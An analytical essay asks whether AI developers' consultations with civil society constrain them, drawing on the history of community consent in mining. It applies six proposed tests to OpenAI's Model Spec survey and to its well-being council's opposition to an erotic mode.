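# Does AI developers' engagement with civil society constrain them? Tests drawn from community consultation in mining

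## AI developers' outreach and the comparison with mining

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They make some effort to talk with civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions, faith bodies, campaign groups and community associations. An engagement is any organised contact in which a company seeks these groups' views, help or agreement. Some engagements constrain the company, which means they lead it to do, delay or drop something when it would otherwise have decided differently. Others improve its reputation without changing its plans. The two kinds can look similar from outside, and the AI industry's record is only a few years long. Mining, oil and gas companies have consulted the people around their projects for decades,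 so researchers have had time to study the results.

### What the developers offer

The developers' forms of outreach differ in how much power they hand over, and a public survey hands over the least because the company writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that describes the behaviour it wants. It found that people largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they did not. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of exercise as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how AI behaves, which is a large claim for a survey when the company decides what to change.

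In a listening session, company staff meet a group, such as clergy or trade unionists, to hear its views. The guests can raise matters that the company did not think to ask about, but the company does not have to respond. An advisory council is a standing group of outsiders chosen by the company. Its members meet repeatedly, see more than guests at a listening session do, and can embarrass the company by resigning, but they have no power to make decisions. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it less than two weeks later, after employees petitioned against one of its members.

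Grants let outside groups hire staff and do their own work, although the company chooses the recipients and can stop paying. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each from the company's nonprofit body for experiments in setting AI rules democratically. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applicants.

Access for outside evaluators goes further. Organisations such as METR, which tests developers' models and reviews their safety claims, learn things the company would otherwise keep to itself, though the terms of access determine what they may publish. Signed agreements come last because they can oblige the company to act, with consequences if it does not. This order is rough, since an agreement with weak clauses may give outsiders less influence than a council whose members the company is afraid to lose.

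### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

The best-known scale for sorting such arrangements comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation when federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods were supposed to involve residents and many city halls resisted. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) equated participation with citizen power and ranked eight kinds of it by how much control citizens have over the result.

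| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens hold full managerial power | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the decision-making seats | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate and make trade-offs with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, sometimes from a few seats on a board; officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
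| 4. Consultation | Officials invite opinions, with no assurance that they will use them | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials announce plans, often late, and offer no channel for a reply | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat people's grievances as faults in the people | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Citizens sit on rubber-stamp committees that officials use to win support | Nonparticipation |

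Arnstein herself puts surveys on the fourth rung, and her complaint about them still applies. Survey after survey had "documented" that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds near their homes, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggested that they might not have ranked playgrounds so high had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. An advisory council belongs somewhere between the first rung and the fifth, depending, on her argument, on whether its members have their own technical help and the backing of an organised community. Grants and evaluator access fit the ladder less neatly, since they supply money and information but no part in decisions. A negotiated agreement would count as partnership.

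Consultation sometimes changes a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in consumer skills. The residents explained that the shopkeepers overcharged but also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. In New Haven, officials ran a meeting of 300 residents from the stage, asked for a show of hands on whether people favoured a health clinic, and called the result participation in planning. Denver's residents had no more formal power than New Haven's, but their planners were willing to learn. Engagement on a low rung of the ladder of participation can therefore still change a decision, but whether it does depends on the goodwill of the people in charge.

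Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and the same act can belong on different rungs. For example, officials could hire poor residents for their knowledge or to keep them quiet, and some mayors privately boasted of doing the latter.

"Participation-washing" is a newer term for the lower rungs as they appear in technology. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned the field against this kind of engagement, which gives the appearance of shared decision-making without changing who decides. "Legitimacy theatre" means the same thing. They distinguished participation as work, usually unpaid, as when web users label images for a company by solving a security puzzle; participation as consultation, in short projects that end when the company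 has what it needs; and participation as justice, in long partnerships that give people more control. They doubted that a company could manage the last of these, mainly because of scale. A developer may consult people in one setting while it designs a product, but it makes its money by selling the product in many others, and each new setting weakens whatever the consultation achieved.

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh and colleagues, 2024) ties this distinction to Arnstein's ladder. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work. Corbett and colleagues applied the ladder to academic writing on participatory AI and found that most of it informed or consulted people. Delgado and colleagues found that participation usually began after developers had made the main design choices. Those findings concern research and professional practice in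 general, not the frontier developers' own programmes. But Elmqvist and colleagues, who favour participation, concede that no community-based process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale to training the largest models. They focus on the systems that others build on top of those models.

### How mining, oil and gas companies came to consult

In 1989 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted Convention 169 on Indigenous and tribal peoples. Governments that ratify it must consult these peoples in good faith, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent", before allowing exploration or extraction of resources on their lands. Canada and Australia, both large mining countries, have not ratified it.

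Pressure on the companies came partly through their lenders. From the 1980s the World Bank Group, which finances governments and private firms, encouraged developing countries to rewrite their mining codes and privatise state companies, and foreign investment rose sharply. Governments had seats on the Bank's board and the companies were its clients, but people living beside the new mines and wells had no official link with it. Critics pressed for a review, and in 2000 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, promised one. Emil Salim, a former environment minister of Indonesia, led it. He held workshops in Brazil, Hungary, Mozambique, Indonesia and Morocco, commissioned six research projects and sent teams to four project sites. Some campaigners walked out of a workshop, calling the review a disguised public relations stunt. Salim recorded the charge in the preface to his final report, the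 Extractive Industries Review's *Striking a Better Balance* (2003).

The report lists what went wrong when companies consulted: documents in a foreign language, meetings at inconvenient times or for selected guests, threats against opponents, and few women in the room. It also gives evidence that companies had a commercial reason to consult better. In Indonesia, foreign firms had frozen or abandoned mining investments worth $2 billion since 1998, and they blamed disruptive activism at mine sites as well as weak government policy. Two oil industry associations had already described community support as "critical to success". Salim concluded that Indigenous peoples and other affected communities have a right to give or refuse consent at every phase of a project, and he urged the Bank to make companies seek it.

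The Bank adopted reforms on revenue disclosure and governance but would not require communities' consent. IFC (2004) announced that the Bank would support only projects with "free, prior, and informed consultation, leading to broad community support". Consultation here means that people have their say but the company or the state decides. The new wording did require broad support, but it did not state who would judge whether a project had it. Campaigners had already criticised management's draft in the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank response to oil gas and mining review completely inadequate* (2004).

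Consent returned in September 2007, when the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four have since reversed their position, according to the United Nations. Canada's ambassador objected that the consent provisions were unduly restrictive, in remarks reposted by Mines and Communities, a website critical of the mining industry. Article 32 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent before approving projects on their lands, and it specifically names mining. Carleton University (2026) finds a notable gap between this and Convention 169, which makes consent an objective of the talks, and traces a continuing dispute in Canadian law and politics to that gap. Article 32 still leaves room for argument, since a state can consult in order to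 obtain consent and fail to get it. Articles 10 and 29 are stricter and rule out relocation, and the storage of hazardous materials on Indigenous lands, without consent. However, the Declaration does not bind states as a treaty would.

A rule with money behind it followed in 2012. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, attaches Performance Standards to its finance, and the seventh deals with Indigenous peoples. The new version required consent for the first time, as the law firm behind Foley Hoag's *The 2012 IFC Performance Standard on Indigenous Peoples* pointed out to its clients. Under the IFC's *Performance Standards*, a company needs consent in four situations:

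- Its project will harm land or resources that Indigenous peoples traditionally own or use.
- It cannot avoid moving them from communal land.
- It cannot avoid significant damage to heritage essential to their identity.
- It wants to use their cultural heritage, including their knowledge, commercially.

This is narrower than what Salim had asked for, because other affected communities need only be consulted. But the standard reaches beyond the IFC's own investments. The Equator Principles' *Evaluating Projects with Affected Indigenous People* (2020) says that banks following the Principles, a voluntary code for financing large projects, should take the standard into account.

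### Consent and the social licence

Free, prior and informed consent is the standard that Indigenous peoples may give or withhold agreement to a project before it starts, with full information and without pressure. The IFC acknowledges that no definition of it is universally accepted. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a UN body of specialists, gives the most detailed account in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018).

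"Free" there means that people face no threats, choose their own representatives and help to design the process. "Prior" means that talks begin while the project is still being planned, and that people have time to decide in their own way. "Informed" means that people know the project's size, its likely harms and whether it could be reversed, in a language they understand, and that they have resources that do not compromise their independence. "Consent" means an explicit agreement, usually in writing, to a decision that has not already been taken, and the parties review it at each new phase of the project.

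People disagree most about what happens after a community refuses consent. The Expert Mechanism holds that Indigenous peoples may withhold consent, and regards the argument over whether this is a "veto" as a distraction that weakens the principle. A state that goes ahead anyway enters what the Mechanism calls a legal grey area. It can be challenged in court, and it has to show that overriding the refusal was necessary and proportionate, which commercial gain alone does not establish. The IFC is firmest on relocation, where the company may not proceed without consent. It also accepts that a community can consent even when some members explicitly disagree. Some disagreement is hard to avoid in all but very small groups, but this rule gives a company some room to choose whose agreement it relies on.

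"Social licence to operate" is a looser idea, meaning the continuing acceptance of a project by the people around it. A company without it can expect protests, lawsuits and delay even when its permits are in order. Salim wanted consent to be the main test of whether a company had a social licence, and the Expert Mechanism likewise describes consent as providing one. Without such a test, a company can claim to have a social licence and nobody can check the claim against a document, because no authority issues these licences.

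### Why mining is a useful comparison

Mining companies and frontier developers are mostly private firms that spend heavily before they know what they will earn. Elmqvist and colleagues put the cost of training some of the largest models at over a billion dollars. Such spending gives firms equally good reasons to want public acceptance and to resist anything that might stop the work. In both industries, the decisions affect outsiders who had no part in making them. Mining also has a long record that can be checked. In *FPIC at the IFC*, Salcito (2020) reviewed eight years of the IFC's investments, 2,116 projects in all, and found no more than four with a documented consent process that communities had accepted.

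Unlike a mine, which has a site and neighbours, an AI model has users everywhere and no place where people could block it, apart from the data centres that run it. This makes it harder to decide who should speak for the people a model affects and what they could refuse.

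## What defenders and critics claim, and six questions to test them

People who run, attend and study AI developers' engagements with civil society disagree about whether these limit the companies. Defenders say they do, critics say they mainly protect the companies' reputations, and others say the result depends on how a company sets up each engagement. These views imply different company behavior, so outsiders can test them against what a company does.

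### The case that engagement constrains

Defenders argue that outsiders know things the company does not and are free of the pressures on it. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument in Vatican City in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV released an encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he says every frontier lab, including his own, works under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that sincere intentions do not remove them. He concludes that labs need "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He adds that the character of an AI model is more a question for the humanities, religion and society at large than for computer scientists. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar case and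 traces one experiment on the conduct of the company's model to a session with outside scholars.

A company also takes a risk when it commits itself in public. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise its approach. Anyone can compare the models' behaviour with the text. If the two differ, the company has to fix the models, change the text publicly, or put up with the complaint. The risk of embarrassment gives it a reason to keep its word, but only if people notice the difference and the company cares about the opinion of someone who objects.

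Outside input can also help people inside the company who already want a change. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, interviewed ten people who build AI commercially. Nearly all saw themselves as mediators between the company's interests and those of outsiders, and tried to push for the outsiders within the limits their employers set. Outsiders will rarely see this happen, because the argument takes place in internal meetings and the company may present the result as its own idea.

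### The case that engagement manages reputation

Critics pay more attention to who controls the process. In *Beyond the Façade*, the human rights lawyer Van Geuns (2025) calls participation in AI governance a performance. Van Geuns says companies fund advisory councils but choose whether to listen to them, and disband panels of ethicists when scrutiny becomes inconvenient. Google's 2019 council fits this only in part, because the dispute that ended it was over its membership, not any advice it had given.

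Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the company decides who takes part, which questions are open to them, and afterwards which recommendations are feasible. It can therefore avoid having to reject advice on a contentious matter by keeping that matter out of the discussion. In OpenAI's survey, for example, participants ranked answers to prompts that the company had picked. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, complains that OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments had no connection with the company's decisions about releasing models, and likens the programme to market research.

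Some critics go further and say that companies use their public concern about safety to influence regulation. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports this charge about the two companies' warnings about their own models, not about their meetings with civil society. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules, shortly before US elections and expected stock market listings. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI answered that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. These replies are partly convincing. A company that asks for regulation is not simply trying to avoid it, although it may still want to write the rules.

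Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, place such behaviour in a wider pattern. They list 27 ways in which AI companies influence regulation and public debate, including sponsoring events, retaliating against whistleblowers and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics without acting on it. They found 249 reported instances in 100 news articles, but this count does not measure how common the behaviour is. A quarter of the articles came from a collection compiled by experts on the subject, and the two people who coded each article initially chose identical labels for only 21 of the 100.

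### The case that the design decides

The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, blames the way companies engage and thinks a different arrangement could work. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) reports that residents near planned AI data centres often say companies consulted them but they still did not feel heard. IHRB attributes this to competition, uncertain regulation, and the scale and urgency of construction, which together encourage companies to favour speed and control over deliberation. It proposes judging engagement by whether it "shifts outcomes" towards the concerns of communities and the wider public, and finds that current practice falls short.

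At the local level, IHRB proposes community benefit agreements, contracts in which a company makes enforceable commitments on matters such as environmental protection and local jobs. IHRB concedes that these agreements depend on a community's capacity and bargaining power, which vary widely. The essay does not describe an agreement that worked, so evidence that design matters has to come from elsewhere.

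Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, provide some of it. They read 22 documents about AI and surveillance systems in three parts of the United States:

- Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported six meetings on the project, but the outsiders it named were professionals such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose data the tool uses do not appear in the documents as participants.
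- Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents and civil rights groups organised against it and spoke at council hearings, and the council renewed it in 2020.
- In Oakland, California, the council may not approve surveillance technology until it has considered a recommendation from the city's Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs.

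Oakland's commission has no veto, but the council cannot lawfully skip it. Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

These are public bodies that answer to voters, and Pandey and Saxena chose the cases for their differences, so the comparison cannot show that Oakland's rule would work on a company. Their general theory is also hard to test, because almost any outcome would fit it. They argue that institutions record input that does not threaten them and filter out the rest, such as demands not to use a system at all. Oakland partly departs from this pattern, but they conclude that the problem there has moved from whether the city listens to whether it obeys its own law. The contrast between Detroit and Oakland is useful without the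 theory, because it shows what changes when consultation becomes a legal condition of the decision.

Cohen and Suzor reach a similar position from democratic theory. People in power respond to the public partly because someone may challenge them, and a challenge requires groups that can organise, a separation of powers so that the company does not judge complaints against itself, and information from independent sources. Van Geuns is contemptuous of current practice but also ends with a design proposal, for public oversight boards with a legal power of veto.

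### What staff in commercial labs reported

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews about what participation is for with nine practitioners at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three outside experts. The researchers worked at a British body that accepts no funding from technology companies. They held the interviews from September 2022 to January 2023, before most of the developers' present programmes began.

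The practitioners thought well of public participation. Some connected it with accountability or doing good, and one said a company building such technology had an obligation to engage people from various backgrounds. Another said it should be good for business, because a company that talks to people makes products they want. In larger companies, staff who hoped to address bias or unfairness often had to present the work to colleagues as a way to raise revenue. The practitioners most often mentioned consulting outsiders, who were usually experts in some field and seldom members of the public.

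Participation faced several obstacles. It took time and money, and many staff had no training in it. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies did not reward staff who took it on. Some staff worried about exploiting the people they consulted, and companies saw commercial and reputational risks in publishing what they had done. Newer general-purpose models made participation harder, because it was unclear what to ask people about a system with so many uses. One interviewee remembered bringing members of the public together to discuss AI models in general terms, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result.

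Groves and colleagues concluded that the labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power over decisions. The most damaging story came from an employee of a large company, who recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The employee also said that five years of bad headlines had affected neither share price nor revenue. If that is right, it is a problem for defenders, who expect embarrassment to keep companies to their word, and for critics, since a company that loses nothing from bad press has little reason to stage engagements to prevent it.

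This one employee supplied most of the paper's harshest quotations, and staff at another company might have described things differently. The sample was only twelve people, three of whom did not allow the researchers to quote them. Most interviewees were already interested in participation, which suggests that the practice was even rarer among colleagues who were not. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), a longer version for policymakers, adds that companies were calling for public participation while cutting the teams most likely to organise it. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team the following March.

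Kallina and colleagues later found much the same in a larger group. They surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system that each had worked on:

| Group | Said the system affected this group | Involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

The most common reason for involving outsiders was to understand their needs, which 58% chose. Only 11% chose giving a say to the people a system affects. Teams usually brought in outsiders to test prototypes or ease of use, after making the main decisions. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or affected people to decide what a system was for, although three had used outside views to check whether a goal management had set was worth pursuing. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", which closely matches the story from the earlier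 study.

The survey has weaknesses too. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the respondents worked across the AI industry, not specifically for frontier developers. But two studies with different methods both found late consultation and pressure for convenient answers, and neither found outsiders with power over a product's purpose.

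### Where the predictions differ

Engagement can constrain a decision only if it happens while the company can still change course. Engagement meant to protect a reputation can happen after the decision, and is most useful to the company around an election, a parliamentary hearing or a share sale. Late consultation alone proves little, because people find it easier to comment on something they can see. It becomes suspicious when the company could have asked earlier and had already announced its plan.

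The guest list should differ too. A company that wants to learn about harm has reason to invite the people most likely to suffer it and the opponents who have studied it, even if they are obscure or hostile. A company that wants endorsement does better with prestigious guests who are unlikely to object publicly. Well-known experts fit both descriptions, so their presence doesn't show which aim the company has. Allegheny County's meetings show how professionals can take the place of the people a system affects without anyone saying so.

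Advice that is easy to follow is also a weak test, though a long list of the resulting changes may look impressive. Both defenders and critics would expect a company to accept a clearer sentence in a policy document. Their expectations differ when following the advice would delay a product or lose a large customer. Defenders should then be able to point to cases in which the company followed the advice, or at least publicly explained why it refused. Critics would expect the company to postpone the matter, narrow the question or look for more agreeable advisers.

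How a company treats its critics may be the clearest sign of whether it values criticism or is managing its reputation. If it values criticism, it should keep inviting a guest who attacks it in the press and keep funding a charity that does so. A company managing its reputation has a reason to drop them. Critics may also leave first, as the digital rights group Access Now did when it resigned from the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and charities together. A departure alone is ambiguous, since people also leave for lack of time or money, but their stated reasons can help explain it.

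People who think the design of the engagement determines whether it constrains a company would expect the same company to give way to outsiders under one arrangement and ignore them under another. They would also expect two companies with very different attitudes to behave alike when the same contract or law binds them. Neither defenders nor critics need to expect these results, because both tend to explain the outcome by what the company wants.

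### Why motive is a poor test

Arguments about engagement often turn into arguments about sincerity, which are hard to settle because goodwill and concern for reputation can coexist. Business Report (2026) quotes Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers. She said that a year earlier she would not have called Anthropic a company that cares about religious ethics, but that this had changed. Even if the meetings were entirely sincere, Anthropic gained a respected person's good opinion in a newspaper. OpenAI lists greater legitimacy among the main aims of its survey, but it may also have been interested in the answers. Motives can also differ within a company. A researcher may organise a meeting to hear criticism while the executive who approves the budget is thinking about press coverage.

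Even if outsiders could reliably read a company's motives, they would not know what it will do. One of Kallina's interviewees, who had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, said management cared only about bad press that might hurt the company's numbers, in which case it would "do a bit". That motive is unattractive, but it gives outsiders some leverage, meaning the ability to harm the company or withhold something it needs. Many of the staff whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had better intentions but could not act on them. Pandey and Saxena argue that officials can filter out inconvenient demands whether or not they act in good faith.

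Goodwill matters, as Denver's planners showed, but a community cannot count on it. It may disappear when the people who have it leave the company or when listening becomes expensive.

### Six questions

Six questions replace the guess about motive with matters that outsiders can look into, provided that they can get the relevant documents.

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision still open? | The company asked before committing itself, and could still have delayed or dropped the plan | The company had already decided, or asked only about details |
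| Did anything traceable change? | A plan, product or rule changed, and evidence links the change to outside input | The company reports meetings and feedback but no change that anyone can identify |
| Who can refuse? | An outside group has a power, in law or contract, to stop the decision | Outsiders can only advise, complain or leave |
| Who pays? | Outside groups have money that the company cannot withdraw when it dislikes their views | The groups depend on money that the company controls |
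| Who checks? | An independent monitor examines the company's conduct and publishes what it finds; the company does not control its staff, budget or publications | The company reports on itself, or decides what the monitor may see or publish |
| Can promises be enforced and critics speak freely? | Outsiders can take a specific promise to a court or arbitrator, and participants can criticise the company without losing access or money | The promise is vague or voluntary, or criticism carries a penalty |

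The answers depend on which decision is in question. A developer may have firmly decided to release a model but not yet settled its safety limits, so the same meeting could pass the tests for the limits and fail them for the release.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) sets a strict standard for traceable change by defining participation as documented influence that someone can link to changes in an AI system or its governance. This standard will miss some real influence, such as a remark that helps an employee win an internal argument. It may also favour small requests, which are easier to record than a demand to abandon a system. A decision to cancel or delay a system should therefore count as a change, and failing the test should mean that nobody has shown any influence, not that there was none.

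A right to refuse is the strongest of these protections, but it doesn't suit every situation. Cohen and Suzor warn that the same groups should not be able to contest every decision, or contest them all to the same degree. A small group with a veto over a chatbot used around the world could block something that millions of people want.

Formal rights are hard to use without money and monitoring. Oakland's commission had a guaranteed place in the process, but its volunteers lacked the staff to get information from city departments. A monitor can have plenty of staff and expertise but work under a contract that lets the company withhold unwelcome findings.

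Enforceable promises and free speech belong in the same question because a company can make such promises in exchange for silence. A charity might agree not to criticise a company in public if the company signs a contract with firm commitments. The contract would bind the company, but other people affected by its decisions would lose a critic who knew how it behaved.

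## Finding out what an engagement changed

A company can easily list changes that followed a consultation. It may have planned some of them before it asked anyone, though, and made others for unrelated reasons. Six steps help to separate these from real influence:

1. Name the decision. "Making AI safer" is too vague to trace, but a company either allows erotic chat for adults or does not.
2. Date it. Find out when the company made the choice, which may be well before it announced it, and when the consultation took place.
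3. Fix what the company planned before it asked. Earlier versions of a policy, launch dates and executives' public statements are the usual evidence. Without this baseline, a company can present any result as a concession.
4. Record what people asked for, including requests that the company refused.
5. Compare the outcome with both the plan and the requests. A rule can change on paper while the product behaves as before, so check the product too.
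6. List the rival causes, meaning anything else that could have produced the same outcome, such as a lawsuit or a technical problem.

Arnstein's account of the Denver planners, who dropped their plan for consumer lessons after hearing from residents, meets most of these. But a sceptic would still want to know the dates, and who else had been asking for the credit institutions that the planners chose instead.

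Most of the evidence for the second and third steps is inside the company. Someone who accepts an invitation can create some evidence of their own by asking at the first meeting what the company currently plans and when it will decide. They can also put requests in writing and ask for written reasons when the company refuses one.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI published enough about its 2025 survey for outsiders to follow most of the steps. The company was deciding how to word contested parts of its Model Spec, and the baseline was the February 2025 version. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), from a later OpenAI project that used the same data, lists the twelve principles from which the company drew its test prompts. They include fairness, expressing uncertainty, and the rules against erotica and targeted political manipulation. OpenAI chose the questions itself,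 which critics of such exercises object to, but it included awkward ones.

The baseline already contained some public input. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes some of the changes in the February version to earlier pilot studies, which also involved about 1,000 people. Some of the agreement found in the later survey may therefore come from that earlier consultation.

Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third of participants in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism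 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, a random ranking would reach about 50%. OpenAI also concedes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the match between the model's rankings and people's may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having the model rank the same answers without the Spec would have helped to separate the two effects.

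OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy and product changes already under way. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. This leaves a gap at the fourth step, because the record of what people asked for is partly OpenAI's inference from how they ranked chatbot answers.

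One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's post, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this holds whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. OpenAI (2025) included the new wording in the version of the Spec it published on October 27, two months after announcing the survey's results.

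That version also contains an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, with a note that pseudoscientific practices can be critiqued. The example concerns the same subject as one of the disagreements the survey found, but that does not show that the survey led to the example, so it counts only as a possible effect.

OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants favoured more tailored political content, which the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI said this matched its existing intentions but needed more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same two outcomes.

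OpenAI had warned that the higher a rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely it was to adopt a change to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that most of the Spec consists of defaults, such as tone or a preference for objectivity, which a user or a business building on the model can override. Above them are hard rules that neither can override, mostly bans on conduct that could cause serious harm or break the law. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the bans on targeted political manipulation and erotica were both at the top level in the February 2025 version, so both refusals fit the warning. The political change that OpenAI did adopt was also to a top-level rule, but it clarified an existing permission.

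There is a reasonable case for this caution. A bad hard rule does more damage than a bad default because it affects everyone and users can't change it. Participants also compared the answers to each prompt in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Someone might welcome a political message written for them without considering what happens when a campaign sends millions of such messages, a risk OpenAI says its reviewers did consider. But as a result, the public has more influence over settings that users could have changed themselves than over rules they can't avoid.

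OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the additions and deletions without mentioning the survey or political content. These sources don't establish whether the sentence on political persuasion survived, so the two wordings have to be compared directly, using the dated versions OpenAI publishes. If the sentence has gone, the survey's clearest result lasted about a year. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI has asked the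 public where they disagree with the new text, which gives outsiders a new baseline for the next revision.

A change to the Spec also does not guarantee a change in a model's behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the Spec 79% of the time on average, and did worse on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation. GPT-4.1 came out before the survey, so this result cannot show whether the new wording had any effect. It does show that the Spec is a poor guide to behaviour on political manipulation, the subject where the survey changed the text. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour.

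The survey had a traceable but small effect. The amendment has a baseline, a date and a published result, and OpenAI attributes it to the survey. The main alternative explanation is that staff might have clarified the sentence anyway, since OpenAI lists confusing wording, internal testing, policy changes and new products among the usual reasons for amendments. Anyone at the company can propose an amendment, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

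### The well-being council and the erotic mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Its members study mental health, child development and how people relate to technology. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company says that the council will advise it and pose questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It also says that individual members advised on parental controls before the council formally existed, and that their comments affected the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress.

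A harder test of the council began on the day OpenAI introduced it, when chief executive Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The announcement of the council did not mention this plan. OpenAI had already been exploring a "grown-up mode" after users and developers asked for one in 2024. Because the plan was older than the council and now had a date, it provides an unusually clear baseline for judging what the council changed.

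According to press reports, the council unanimously opposed the erotic mode in January 2026. OpenAI, which had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, did not drop the plan then. It delayed the launch again and shelved the mode in March. This outcome matched what the council wanted, and it affected a product that some customers had asked for rather than the wording of a policy. If the council caused it, this would be the most important effect of any engagement considered here.

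But the reports give other reasons for the decision, and some explain the delays better than the shelving. Errors in the age check explain the delays best. OpenAI had tied the launch to age verification from the start, and the first postponement came before the council's January objection, so the objection cannot have caused it. One report put the system's error rate at about 10%, and another at about 12%. If those figures describe minors whom the system took for adults, roughly one teenager in ten would have got through. Technical trouble with the product itself could also have caused delay. But a company that still wanted the product could keep working on both problems, so they are less convincing as reasons to shelve it.

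The objections of staff and investors explain the shelving better, because a more accurate age check would not necessarily have satisfied them. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because families had already sued it over suicides in which they said ChatGPT had played a part, and a sexual product would have added to the legal risk. The council's opposition belongs with these causes, but no public evidence shows how much it mattered. Although it was not the stated reason, it may have helped employees who already disliked the idea argue against it, an effect that practitioners described in interviews with Kallina and colleagues. Investors may also have worried because they knew that the company's own experts opposed the plan.

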